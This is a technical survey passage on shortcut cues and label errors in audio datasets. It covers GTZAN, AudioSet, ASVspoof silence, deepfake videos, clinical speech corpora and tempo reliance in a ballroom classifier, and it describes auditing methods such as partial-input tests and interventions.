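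Sturm also trained and tested five classifiers on random halves of GTZAN, and then on halves that had no artist in common. Separating the artists lowered accuracy by 7 to 25 percentage points. The classifier that lost 25 points had been significantly better than three of the others on the random halves, but was statistically indistinguishable from two of them once the artists were separated. Removing the repeated and distorted excerpts from the random halves made little difference to any classifier except one that relies on the most similar training examples, whose accuracy fell from about 63% to 60%.

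### The 2016 study: cues below the range of hearing

Reported accuracies for one family of classifiers had reached 91.4% on GTZAN. These classifiers used the scattering transform, which splits a recording into frequency bands, tracks the strength of each band over time and, in further layers, measures how that strength fluctuates. A support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes in a high-dimensional space, then assigned the genre.

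In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) set out to explain this success. They noticed from the transform's design that 12 of its 85 first-layer bands are centred below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing. They then made three changes.

The first was a new division of GTZAN, for which the researchers removed 70 repeated or distorted excerpts and assigned 640 of the rest to training and 290 to testing, with no artist in both sets. Separately, they filtered the test recordings, reducing the energy below 20 Hz to at most a thousandth of its original level, and could not hear the difference. The table gives the average recall over the ten genres, in percent; guessing would give 10%.

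| Input to the classifier | Random division | Artists separated | Random, filtered | Separated, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram, no scattering | 78.0 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 30.1 |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2 | 55.0 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0 | 66.5 | 50.8 | 44.5 |
| Scattering, time and frequency | 87.2 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 55.1 |
| The same, adaptive version | 85.6 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 44.5 |
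| Scattering, three layers | 83.6 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 53.2 |

The remaining change was to replace the support vector machine with a decision tree, which makes it easier to see which bands matter because it compares one number at a time with a threshold. Trees given the full inputs reached 72% to 80% on the random division and 42% to 50% with the artists separated. A tree given only the 12 inaudible bands reached 60.4% on the random division and 22.5% with the artists separated.

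Inaudible sound predicted the genre, probably in large part by identifying the artist or the recording session. The filtering results are harder to interpret because the classifiers had trained on unfiltered music. With the artists separated, filtering lowered the one-layer classifier's score by about 33 points, although a tree using only the inaudible bands scored just 12 points better than guessing. Some of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and not from the missing cue.

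### The 2019 study: measuring each effect

The new division in the 2016 study changed the training and test recordings together, so either could have caused the drop. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, avoided this by testing every trained classifier under several conditions. Their method, the regulated bootstrap, works as follows:

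1. For each genre, draw 100 training excerpts at random, putting each one back after drawing it. This gives about 63 different excerpts, and the rest are for testing.
2. Make a second test collection by deleting every excerpt whose artist is also in the training data.
3. If this leaves fewer than ten excerpts of a genre, reserve all the excerpts by randomly chosen artists until there are at least ten, and draw the training excerpts again from the others.

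The researchers also made a copy of each test collection with the sound below 20 Hz filtered out. They repeated the draw 40 times and each time combined 12 kinds of input with 8 learning methods, which gave 3,840 classifiers in total.

Deleting the shared artists lowered mean recall by 8.5 points on average. Deleting the same number of excerpts at random did not have this effect. A straight line describes the relation well:

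recall on new artists = 0.712 × recall on the full test + 0.034

A classifier with 50% recall on the full test would be expected to reach 39% on new artists. Recall for blues, which had nine artists, fell by 19 points, a loss of more than half.

Filtering lowered performance by 9.8 points on average, but the effect depended on the kind of input. Classifiers with scattering inputs lost between 41% and 57% of their recall, while the average loss for any other kind of input was at most 4%. Recall fell by only 5.5% for hip-hop, compared with 37.2% for jazz, which suggests that the losses did not come from removing real musical information, such as the deep bass drums in hip-hop.

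For the scattering classifiers, filtering out the inaudible sound and testing on new artists together lowered performance by less than the sum of their separate effects. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues suggest that the cues overlap, because excerpts by one artist often share recording conditions. Filtering also changed the ranking of the classifiers more than testing on new artists did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.91 between the full test and the test on new artists, and 0.52 between the full test and its filtered copy.

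The researchers left the classifiers untuned to get a wide range of scores, so the averages do not reflect how well the best systems of the time performed. Also, the method can only measure the effects of cues that someone has already identified.

### What software can find

Agnew and colleagues counted 4,345 citations for GTZAN in 2024, the most of any music dataset they examined. Finding its faults now takes less manual work. In *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio*, Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues (2025) used a pretrained encoder to turn recordings into vectors and ranked likely faults for a person to review. They measured the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if every real fault ranks above everything else.

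The method scored 0.977 at finding duplicates in GTZAN, compared with 0.003 for a fingerprinting program. It scored only 0.18 at finding wrong labels, while a random order would score about 0.1. It found wrong labels much better on another dataset, scoring 0.93, but there the researchers had swapped 5% of the labels at random. Real labelling errors are probably harder to find because they are more plausible than random ones.

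Wrong labels can also be consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, found that automatic detection caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of these errors, because a model trained on a consistent error learns it as the rule. The manual review used for comparison took seven people about two years.

### Label errors in AudioSet

Google, which created AudioSet, had experts check ten random clips for most of the dataset's labels. Many labels scored poorly, and the company began to relabel up to 1,000 clips for each. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) gives an estimated error rate above 50% for 30% of the labels. Because ten clips is a small sample, a label's true error rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level even if all ten are correct.

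The quality check also didn't count missing labels, as *PSLA* (2021) points out. In a smaller training set that Google balanced across labels, 5,309 clips have the label "Speech", but only 55 have "Male Speech", 55 "Female Speech" and 128 "Child Speech". Most of the specific labels must be missing, yet "Male Speech" got 90% in the check. *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification* (2021) explains that annotators were asked about only a few possible sounds in each clip. During training, correctly detecting an unlabeled sound increases a network's loss.

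AudioSet is not unusual in this respect. A check of 11,847 clips for *FSD50K* (2020), another collection of everyday sounds, found that 94.3% of the labels were correct but 50.9% of the clips were missing at least one label.

Google later had annotators label every distinct sound and mark its start and end in 16,996 evaluation clips and 103,463 training clips, about 5% of the training set. The original labels did not include these times.

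Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AudioSet-R*, tried to replace the labels automatically, using a chain of AI models to describe the clips and assign new labels. They trained five classifiers on each set of labels and report that the new labels improve performance. But on each set of test labels, all five did better when trained on the matching set. Each set is therefore consistent with itself, but we can't tell from the scores which is more accurate. To find out, people would have to listen to a sample of the clips that are labelled differently in the two sets.

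### When the training data are secret

Agnew and colleagues found 77 proprietary datasets in their review of research papers, and the developers had not released 61 of them. Asking for a copy often fails. *A quest through interconnected datasets* (2024) notes that researchers are reluctant to share audio datasets even after promising in print that they will.

An auditor can still examine the test data and make an informed guess about whether it overlaps with the training data. LibriVox or collections derived from it appeared in 35 of the 59 speech papers that Agnew and colleagues reviewed, so a test on public audiobooks is unlikely to be independent. Similarly, *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) counts 69 datasets that pair audio with text, 23 of them based on YouTube and 21 on the sound-sharing site Freesound. Recordings made after a model's release cannot have been in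 its training data, although other recordings of the same speakers or places may have been.

A cooperative developer could search the training data for fingerprints of the auditor's test clips and report the number of matches. It could also supply counts of each label by device, site and source. Neither step requires sharing any audio.

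## Testing whether the label can be predicted without the target sound

An auditor can also test a collection by removing the target sound from every recording, training a classifier on what is left and checking whether it still predicts the labels. If the labels describe voices and the voices have been removed, a good score suggests that something else in the recordings reveals the labels. The auditor does not need to know in advance what that is, so the test can uncover artifacts that are missing from the checklist.

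Researchers who work with text call this a partial-input test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break it into four steps, which for speech are:

1. Decide which part of each recording to keep, such as the non-speech.
2. Reduce all the training and test recordings to that part.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training recordings.
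4. Test it on the reduced test recordings.

The auditor then compares the score with two others. The first comes from the same type of classifier trained and tested on full recordings, and shows how much the removed part adds. The second is chance level, the best score a program can get without using the audio, and shows whether the remaining part contains anything useful. Chance level is 50% for the EER, 0.5 for the AUC, and the share of the most common label for accuracy. For weighted F1, the auditor has to calculate it for each collection. In a small collection, it also helps to shuffle the labels among the speakers and repeat the whole test many times to see how high a score luck alone can produce.

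*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for errors in the work of AI agents, points out that a score well above the floor shows that a cue exists, but not that any other model uses it. Such a score therefore establishes only the first condition for a shortcut.

A score no better than guessing proves even less, because the classifier may still rely on a pattern that can only be detected in the full recording. Feng and colleagues showed how this can happen with text by altering a collection of sentence pairs so that two code words, one in each sentence, jointly determined the label. Neither word revealed the label by itself, so a model needed both sentences to use the pattern, and with both it could get every label right. The audio equivalent would be a collection in which the recording volume varies at random, but the noise is always louder relative to the voice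 in recordings with one of the labels. The noise level in the silent parts alone would reveal almost nothing about the label, but a classifier given the full recording could compare the noise with the voice.

### Cutting out the speech

The usual tool for separating speech from non-speech is a voice activity detector, which classifies each short stretch of audio as one or the other. The simplest detectors count a stretch as speech if it has enough energy, and others are small neural networks. If there is a transcript, an alternative is forced alignment, in which a speech recogniser matches the words to the audio and records when each one starts and ends.

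All of these tools make errors, which can create or hide a cue. Quiet speech that the detector misses ends up in the "silence". This is a particular danger in clinical recordings, because patients' weak or slurred voices are probably harder to detect, which may leave more speech in their "silence" than in healthy people's. Silence with no speech in it can still include breathing and swallowing, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*.

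Leftover silence can also distort a test on speech alone. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested SENet, a fake-speech detector, on ASVspoof 2019 recordings after cutting out the silence. SENet's EER was 20.1% when the voice activity detector worked in steps of 10 milliseconds, and 8.7% with steps of 30 milliseconds, which leave more silence behind.

Cutting out the speech and joining the remaining silence can produce a small jump in the waveform at each join. The number of jumps then indicates how often the speaker paused, and the length of the joined silence indicates for how long in total. Joins can also damage real evidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested another detector, LCNN, without silence, its error rate on one method of voice conversion rose from 1.4% to 12.1%. They suspect that the cuts disrupted the transitions between speech and silence, to which LCNN's input features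 may be sensitive.

Overwriting the unwanted part with zeros avoids the joins and preserves the timing of the rest. The classifier can still measure how long the missing part lasted, which is a problem if the auditor wants to exclude duration as a cue, but useful for testing whether duration is enough to predict the label.

### Silence in fake speech

Müller and colleagues reduced each ASVspoof 2019 recording to one number, the length of its opening silence in seconds. A small neural network trained on this number had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the evaluation part and an accuracy of up to 85%. The EER is the better evidence, because a program that labelled every recording fake would have an accuracy of 90%.

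They also trained three larger networks on the audio itself. These had EERs between 5.9% and 8.3% with the opening and closing silence left in, and between 26% and 27% with it trimmed. When the networks received a random 2.4-second slice of each untrimmed recording, which often missed the opening, their EERs were between 19% and 25%. With trimmed or sliced recordings, all three did worse than the small network that received only the length of the silence.

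In another experiment, the researchers trimmed only the test recordings, and the EER of one network rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. The network had trained on untrimmed recordings, so part of that increase may come from the unfamiliar input. That explanation does not apply to the increase in the first experiment.

Trimming removes the silence along with any sounds in it, so these results do not show whether the length of the silence or the sounds in it mattered. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by training and testing three detectors on several versions of the ASVspoof 2019 recordings. The table gives the EER, in percent, on the evaluation part.

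| Version of the recordings | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Silence overwritten, timing kept | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Speech overwritten, silence kept | 6.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| Silence cut out | 20.1 | 26.4 | 21.0 |

Overwriting the silence removes its sound but keeps its length and position, and the detectors still did well. Cutting the silence out removes the timing too, and they did badly. Most of the benefit of silence therefore seems to come from its timing, which both Müller and colleagues and the ASVspoof organisers consider an illegitimate cue. However, the joins and the shorter recordings may also have contributed to the high error rates in the last row.

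The proportion of silence in each recording is enough to get an EER of 18.2% without a neural network. It barely helps detect voice conversion, with EERs of 46% to 47% for the three methods in the evaluation set, because converted speech keeps the original speaker's pauses. SENet still had EERs between 6% and 20% for these methods when the speech was overwritten, so the sounds in the silent parts must contain some evidence of conversion.

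The ASVspoof organisers ran a similar check on the 2021 competition without telling the participants. They used an energy-based detector to remove the non-speech from some of the test recordings. According to Liu and colleagues, the top systems for logical access had EERs below 10% on the ordinary test and above 20% on the trimmed recordings. The organisers also removed different silences and tested their own baseline systems. For one baseline, removing the non-speech at both ends raised the EER from 9.3% to 34.0%, while removing only the non-speech between words lowered it to 8.8%.

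The length of non-speech can also vary between collections of genuine speech. Using only the share of non-speech, Liu and colleagues distinguished the genuine ASVspoof 2019 recordings from those in two other collections with EERs of 12% and 14%. They suspect this is partly why the competing systems, which were trained on ASVspoof 2019, often misclassified genuine speech from the other collections as fake.

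### A 30-millisecond silence in fake videos

FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M are two widely used collections of real and manipulated videos of celebrities. The manipulation covers the whole video in FakeAVCeleb but only certain words in AV-Deepfake1M. *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) found that videos with fake sound in both collections usually start with 25 to 30 milliseconds of near-silence, while the real ones start with noise. In ASVspoof 2019, by contrast, the genuine recordings have the longer silences. Smeu and colleagues suspect that the synthetic audio was slightly shorter than the video and that the software filled the gap.

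Ranking the videos by the length of the opening silence alone separated real videos from those with both fake sound and fake picture, with an AUC of 0.984 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.982 on AV-Deepfake1M. Trimming the opening reduced the AUC to 0.548 and 0.506, respectively. An auditor listening to the clips would probably not notice 30 milliseconds of silence. The loudest sample in that period works just as well as a cue.

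Trimming the test videos affected existing detectors to different degrees. The AUC of RawNet2, which uses only the sound, fell from 0.999 on both collections to 0.973 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.881 on AV-Deepfake1M. The AUC of a detector that compares sound and picture fell from 0.992 to 0.549 on AV-Deepfake1M. That detector had therefore learned little except the silence, whereas RawNet2 had also learned other cues.

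Smeu and colleagues propose to remedy this by training only on real videos, so that the model can't learn to rely on differences between real and fake ones. Their system, AVH-Align, uses a pretrained encoder to turn the sound and the lip movements into separate vectors, 25 times a second. A small network learns to match each sound vector to the lip vector from the same moment rather than to those from just before or after. The system treats a video as fake if the two match poorly. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same design the usual way, on labelled real and fake videos. The table gives the AUCs before and after trimming the test videos.

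| Training videos | FakeAVCeleb, original | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, original | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake, FakeAVCeleb | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.690 | 0.636 |
| Real and fake, AV-Deepfake1M | 0.775 | 0.708 | 1.000 | 0.831 |
| Real only | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.859 | 0.835 |

The remedy makes the scores far less sensitive to trimming, but it is not a much better detector than a model trained on labelled fakes from the same collection. It scores only 0.004 higher than that model on trimmed AV-Deepfake1M videos, and lower on FakeAVCeleb. It does better when the labelled model has not seen fakes from the test collection, for example scoring 0.835 against 0.636 on trimmed AV-Deepfake1M. Smeu and colleagues always trained on untrimmed videos, so they did not test the simpler remedy of trimming the training videos as well.

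Training on real videos also does not guarantee that the remaining cue is legitimate. The researchers note that separating sound from picture and recombining them can put the two out of sync even when nobody altered the content. A poor match may therefore partly reflect how the dataset's makers processed the fakes, and a genuine video with badly synchronised sound could look fake.

### Silence in clinical speech

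The Pitt corpus is the largest publicly accessible collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In its best-known task, patients and healthy older people describe the same picture to an interviewer. For *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, researchers used transcript timestamps to extract the silence from one recording each of 168 patients and 99 healthy people. They joined the silent pieces and trained wav2vec 2.0, an encoder pretrained on unlabelled speech, to predict the diagnosis from the first 35 seconds. They repeated this with other collections and with a cleaned version of Pitt, which had less steady background noise and equalised volume. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

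| Collection | Full recordings | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital | 81.0 | 57.3 |

The 98.9% accuracy is far above the baseline of about 63%, which a model would reach on the Pitt participants by always answering "patient". After cleaning, accuracy from silence alone is no higher than that baseline. The cue was therefore probably background noise or volume rather than the lengths of the pauses, which the researchers had deliberately left out. Other researchers made the competition datasets ADReSS and ADReSSo from Pitt recordings by removing noise and equalising the volume. Accuracy from silence in ADReSSo is about ten points above that dataset's baseline, so their cleaning may have left a trace of the cue.

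The researchers also trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It identified the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy on Pitt, compared with 64.1% on the Mandarin collection, probably because both voices were recorded with the same background noise. But what a clinician says can also depend on the patient's condition. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-Speaker Dysarthria Detection During Awake Craniotomy* (2026), which uses recordings from brain operations on conscious patients, warns that the clinicians' speech is correlated with the label. An auditor should therefore test the interviewer's voice separately from the silence.

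Dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking, provides a second case. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech*, tested seven classification methods on two collections built for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions do no harm. They used forced alignment to separate speech from non-speech, and tested each speaker with a classifier trained on all the others.

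On UA-Speech, which has 15 patients and 13 healthy speakers, six of the seven methods classified between 84.5% and 100% of the speakers correctly from non-speech. On the smaller TORGO dataset, one neural network reached 71.1% with speech and 100% with non-speech. The estimated ratio of speech to noise was lower for the patients, by about 11 decibels in UA-Speech and 6 decibels in TORGO. Quieter voices could explain part of these gaps, but they cannot easily explain why the methods can identify patients from non-speech alone. UA-Speech has more than twice as much non-speech as speech per speaker, which gives non-speech an advantage in the comparison.

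The seventh method, a small classifier on a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder, reached only 58.3% accuracy on the non-speech parts of UA-Speech, where always answering "patient" would give 54%. An auditor who had tried only this method might have concluded that the label could not be predicted from non-speech. The method was no better at detecting the disorder from speech, where it reached 54.8%.

Researchers still use both collections to study dysarthria. *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025), for example, uses both and removes the opening and closing silence from UA-Speech. Trimming the silence removes some cues, but any background noise remains during the words.

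### Five clinical collections

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) looks for the same problem in five collections. DAIC-WOZ contains interviews about depression, TORGO covers dysarthria, and Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL cover Parkinson's disease. Everyone in the fifth, UCLASS, stutters, so the researchers predicted whether each recording was made in a clinic or at University College London.

They compared full recordings with only the first second of each recording and with the non-speech parts joined together, then repeated everything after noise reduction. They represented each input with ComParE (6,373 acoustic measurements), eGeMAPS (88 acoustic measurements), and vectors from wav2vec 2.0. For every test they used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and trained the classifier on about 80% of the speakers and tested it on the rest.

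The table gives their weighted F1 scores without noise reduction, first for full recordings and then for silence. The number of people tested and the floor are calculated from the size and make-up of each collection. UCLASS has no floor because Jouaiti and Ma do not report how many recordings come from each site.

| Collection | People tested | Floor | ComParE | eGeMAPS | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
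| TORGO | 3 | about 0.5 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 55 | 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| UCLASS (site) | 26 | – | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | 7 | about 0.5 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | 22 | about 0.5 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |

Jouaiti and Ma argue that if the classifiers mainly used signs of illness, they should do better on full recordings and much worse on silence. They conclude that the classifiers may be using other cues, since results on silence "frequently matched or exceeded" those on full audio. In the table, silence matches or exceeds full audio in 8 of 15 comparisons, all from TORGO, DAIC-WOZ and UCLASS. After noise reduction, it does so in only 3 of 15.

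Equal scores can also mean that neither input predicts the label. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 people are not depressed. A program that always answers "not depressed" gets an F1 of 0.86 for that label and 0 for "depressed", so its weighted F1 is 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66. Of the 18 scores that Jouaiti and Ma report for this collection, eight are no higher than that. Their classifier gave the two groups equal weight in training, so it could have learned something and still scored below 0.66. An AUC would have shown whether it had. The similar scores for DAIC-WOZ are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

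The TORGO scores are much higher, but testing on a fifth of the 15 speakers means testing on only three people. Each person contributes many recordings, but a classifier tends to give all of one person's recordings the same label. A classifier that labelled each person at random would get all three right one time in eight. The case against TORGO is still strong, mainly because Schu and colleagues tested every speaker in turn and used a different method to find the speech. Jouaiti and Ma also report that equalising the loudness of the recordings did not remove the cue, since a classifier then scored 0.92 on the silence.

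The two Parkinson's collections give less reason for suspicion. In MDVR-KCL, scores from silence were 0.15 to 0.35 lower than scores from full recordings, but after noise reduction the ComParE score for silence rose from 0.52 to 0.87. With about seven people in the test, this may be luck, or the noise reduction may have introduced an artifact. In Neurovoz, scores from silence were nearly as high as scores from full recordings with two of the three descriptions, although the protocol specifies the same room and equipment for everyone. With 22 people, a score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.10 if it behaves like an accuracy, so the small differences are weak evidence.

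Leftover speech could also explain the good scores. Jouaiti and Ma counted audio as speech only if their voice activity detector gave it a score of at least 0.8, and they lowered this threshold only for recordings in which the detector had found no speech. This strict threshold may leave weak speech in the audio treated as silence, and both Parkinson's disease and dysarthria can weaken the voice.

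Classifiers predicted the recording site of UCLASS samples from silence with an F1 of up to 0.89, which fell to 0.66 after noise reduction. The site is unrelated to diagnosis in UCLASS because everyone in it stutters. If a collection recruited its patients at one site and its healthy volunteers at another, a model could use the same background noise to predict the diagnosis.

### Pauses as symptoms

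Illness can change how people pause, so a good score from silence is not always a sign of an artifact. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a paper on measuring the severity of speech disorders, examines noise, duration and speech rate as possible shortcuts, but notes that people speak more slowly as their disorder gets worse. The total length of a recording partly reflects this slowing, but adding silence at the end also changes it. Noise estimates track severity in cancers of the mouth and larynx, because the illness alters the energy of the voice, but the estimates also vary with the recording conditions.

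An auditor can narrow down the cue by testing the timing of the silences separately from their sound. Replacing all speech with the same tone and all silence with zeros leaves only the pattern of pauses. If that pattern predicts the diagnosis, a clinician can judge whether it fits the disease. If background noise cut into pieces of equal length predicts the diagnosis instead, the cue is more likely to be the room or the microphone, although the noise may also contain breathing, which could be a symptom.

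The audio before a participant starts to speak is useful for this test because it contains no pauses between words. In TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma detected no speech in the first second of 85% of the recordings, yet classifiers that received only that second scored between 0.75 and 0.87. The delay before the first word could still be a symptom if the recording began when the participant saw the prompt, so the auditor also has to find out who started the recorder and when.

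## Changing a recording and watching the decision

To find out whether a classifier uses a suspected cue, an auditor changes the cue in the test recordings, leaves the target sound intact and measures how the output changes. Such a change is called an intervention.

### Choosing the change, its size and a control

Before editing a recording, it helps to predict which way the detector's decision will move. Genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 tend to have longer silences than fakes. If a detector uses that cue, adding silence to a fake should make it look more genuine, and trimming silence from a genuine recording should make it look more fake. If both edits make recordings look fake, the detector may be reacting to unfamiliar input rather than to the length of the silence.

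The change should be large enough to remove or reverse the cue, but stay within the range of real recordings and leave the target sound intact. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) trimmed the start and end of ASVspoof 2019 recordings wherever the sound was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest stretch, with less than a ten-thousandth of its energy. It also tried limits of 20 and 15 decibels. The 15-decibel limit removes sound at either end with less than about a thirtieth of the peak energy, which can include quiet speech. An effect that appears only at such an extreme setting may come from damage to the speech.

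A changed label also means little without a control. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, wrote software that searches for the frequencies a music classifier depends on most. Altering one of about 240,000 frequencies in a recording changed the genre label 58% of the time, and altering five changed it 78% of the time. Because the software chose which frequencies to alter, random edits would probably change the label less often. But because such small edits can change the label, an auditor who changes one property of a recording and sees a new label has not necessarily found the main cue.

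A good control changes something that should not matter, by a similar amount and with the same software. Suppose adding half a second of silence at the start of each recording changes 30% of the decisions, while adding it at the end changes 5%. Both edits lengthen the recording equally, so length alone explains at most a small part of the effect.

To separate the effect of losing the cue from the effect of unfamiliar input, Elabid and Arar trained detectors on trimmed and untrimmed recordings and tested each on both. They used a frozen speech encoder, WavLM Base, and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. When they trimmed only the test recordings, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. Detectors trained and tested on trimmed recordings also did worse at every layer than detectors trained and tested with the silence left in, and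 unfamiliar input cannot explain this difference.

Everything except the change to the recordings has to stay the same. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) keep the number of recordings, the labels, the model's design, all training settings and the computer environment fixed, and have the same person run every experiment on a given model.

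Even an auditor's careful edit can have side effects inside the network. Elabid and Arar found that padding a recording with silence (zeros) changes how the encoder WavLM Base represents the speech itself, because the first layer rescales its output by an average and a spread calculated over the whole recording, including the zeros. In the fourth layer, the vectors for the original part of the recording differed from the unpadded ones by 31% on average. The usual method for making an encoder ignore padding reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, because the method does not apply to the first layer.

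### A ballroom classifier that followed the tempo

Sturm's 2016 study of a ballroom-dance classifier is an early and unusually thorough example. The classifier used an algorithm that had won a 2013 competition for recognising Latin music genres. Sturm trained it on 492 excerpts from the Ballroom collection, merging the two kinds of waltz to leave seven labels, and tested it on the other 206. It labelled 190 correctly, or 92%, compared with 14% for random guessing.

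The collection's creators wanted systems to learn repeating rhythmic patterns. The classifier's design at least made that possible. It compares each ten-second segment of music with copies of that segment delayed by up to four seconds, then passes only the pattern of similarities to a neural network. This discards most information about pitch and instruments.

Sturm used software that can change a recording's tempo without changing its pitch, or the reverse. For each test excerpt the classifier had labelled correctly, Sturm increased the change in steps of 1% until the label became wrong, and for the 16 it had labelled incorrectly, until the label became right. Pitch shifts of up to 16% made little difference, but tempo changes of at most 6% were enough to lower the score to chance or raise it to 100%.

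The pitch shifts serve as a control. They were made with the same software and were larger, so processing the audio does not by itself explain the tempo results. The control is imperfect because the classifier's input would also hide most changes in sound quality that the software introduced.

Searching for a change that makes the classifier mislabel each excerpt also makes it look more fragile than it would be under random changes of the same size. Another test avoided this by stretching or compressing every excerpt by 32 different amounts, up to 15% either way. The classifier still recognised about 47% of the cha-cha versions and 66% of the waltz versions. It mislabelled most versions of every other dance.

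Sturm could also choose the wrong answer in advance by changing a recording's tempo, which left its rhythmic pattern the same. The model labelled all the cha-cha test excerpts as rumbas at 95 to 96.5 beats per minute, tangos at 129 to 130.5, waltzes at about 140 to 144 and sambas at 144.5 to 147.5.

To remove the music, Sturm made 200 recordings of identical 68-millisecond bursts of noise, each recording with a steady rate between 50 and 260 bursts per minute. The classifier confidently assigned different dances to different rates. For jive, quickstep and tango, these rates matched the tempos of the training excerpts. The samba rates matched half the usual tempo, and the cha-cha and rumba rates matched double the usual tempo.

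Sturm then made every second, third or fourth burst stand out, either by making it louder or by removing low frequencies from the others. Most labels stayed the same, and stressing every third beat, the most basic feature of a waltz, did not make the label "waltz" more likely. Unlike the usual intervention, this one changes a property that the classifier should detect. If the label stays the same after such a change, the classifier probably isn't using that property.

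Sturm generated 6,020 random drum patterns with jive instruments at jive tempo, and the classifier gave 447 of them its maximum confidence. It labelled 128 of these as jive, 122 as waltz and 79 as tango. If tempo alone determined the label, nearly all 447 would have been labelled jive. Sturm concludes only that the classifier relies on some cue closely related to tempo.

A comparison with a much simpler program supports this. That program received only the tempo of each excerpt and copied the label of the training excerpt with the nearest tempo. It did far better than chance but confused dances with similar tempos. When Sturm halved or doubled the tempo for certain dances, the program did about as well as the neural network. However, he used the excerpts' labels to decide which tempos to change, apparently for the test excerpts too, which gave the program a hint about the answer. The second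 result therefore shows how well tempo could work if a classifier had another cue for choosing between a tempo and its double.

### Whether tempo is a fair cue

One can reply that tempo is a real property of a dance, so the classifier did nothing wrong. The collection's creators themselves called tempo one of the most important features for recognising dance music. Sturm gives four answers:

- Researchers usually treat rhythm and tempo separately, and some of the creators' own measurements of rhythm ignore tempo.
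- The official tempos decide which music is eligible for competitions. They do not define the styles, and several excerpts in the collection break them.
- The original task was to recognise rhythmic patterns, and calling tempo the goal after seeing the results changes the task.
- A user who needs to find or compose rhythmic patterns would get little help from this classifier.

Most of this depends on the intended use. Someone who sorts music for competitions could reasonably use tempo, so the second and fourth answers matter little in that case. But the official tempo ranges overlap. A cha-cha should have 120 to 128 beats per minute and a tango 124 to 132, so even at a competition, the classifier would need another cue to tell which dance a recording at 126 is for.

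### Building perfect and worse-than-chance detectors

Sturm looked for a cue that was already in the collection. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, instead added cues of their own to see whether fake-speech detectors would learn them. They used the ASVspoof 2019 logical access data and tried five changes, one at a time:

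- compressing recordings as MP3 files at between 16 and 256 kilobits per second
- adding white noise, with the speech between 1 and 1,000 times as strong
- setting the loudness to a random level within an 18-decibel range
- replacing some of the non-speech with zeros
- applying mu-law coding, a telephone technique that rounds each sample to one of a small number of levels

They applied each change to only one class in the training data, for example to all the fakes. In the test data, they applied it either to the same class or to the other one. A detector that has learned the planted cue should do very well in the first case. In the second, it should systematically give wrong answers, because the genuine recordings now carry the cue that marked fakes in training.

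An EER above 50% means the detector tends to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech. At 100%, reversing all its answers would make it perfect.

The table gives the EER in percent when only the fakes in the training data were changed. The first number in each cell is for a Gaussian mixture model, an older method that describes each class by a set of overlapping bell curves. Its EER on the original data was 7.9%. The second number is for the neural network AASIST, which Sahidullah and colleagues tested in their follow-up. They also added the control in the last column, where training used the original recordings and both classes were changed in the test.

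| Change | Fakes changed in the test | Genuine speech changed in the test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.0 / 0.5 | 97.9 / 36.0 | 44.8 / 3.7 |
| White noise | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 52.6 / 14.7 |
| Loudness | 7.8 / 1.3 | 9.0 / 9.9 | 8.7 / 2.3 |
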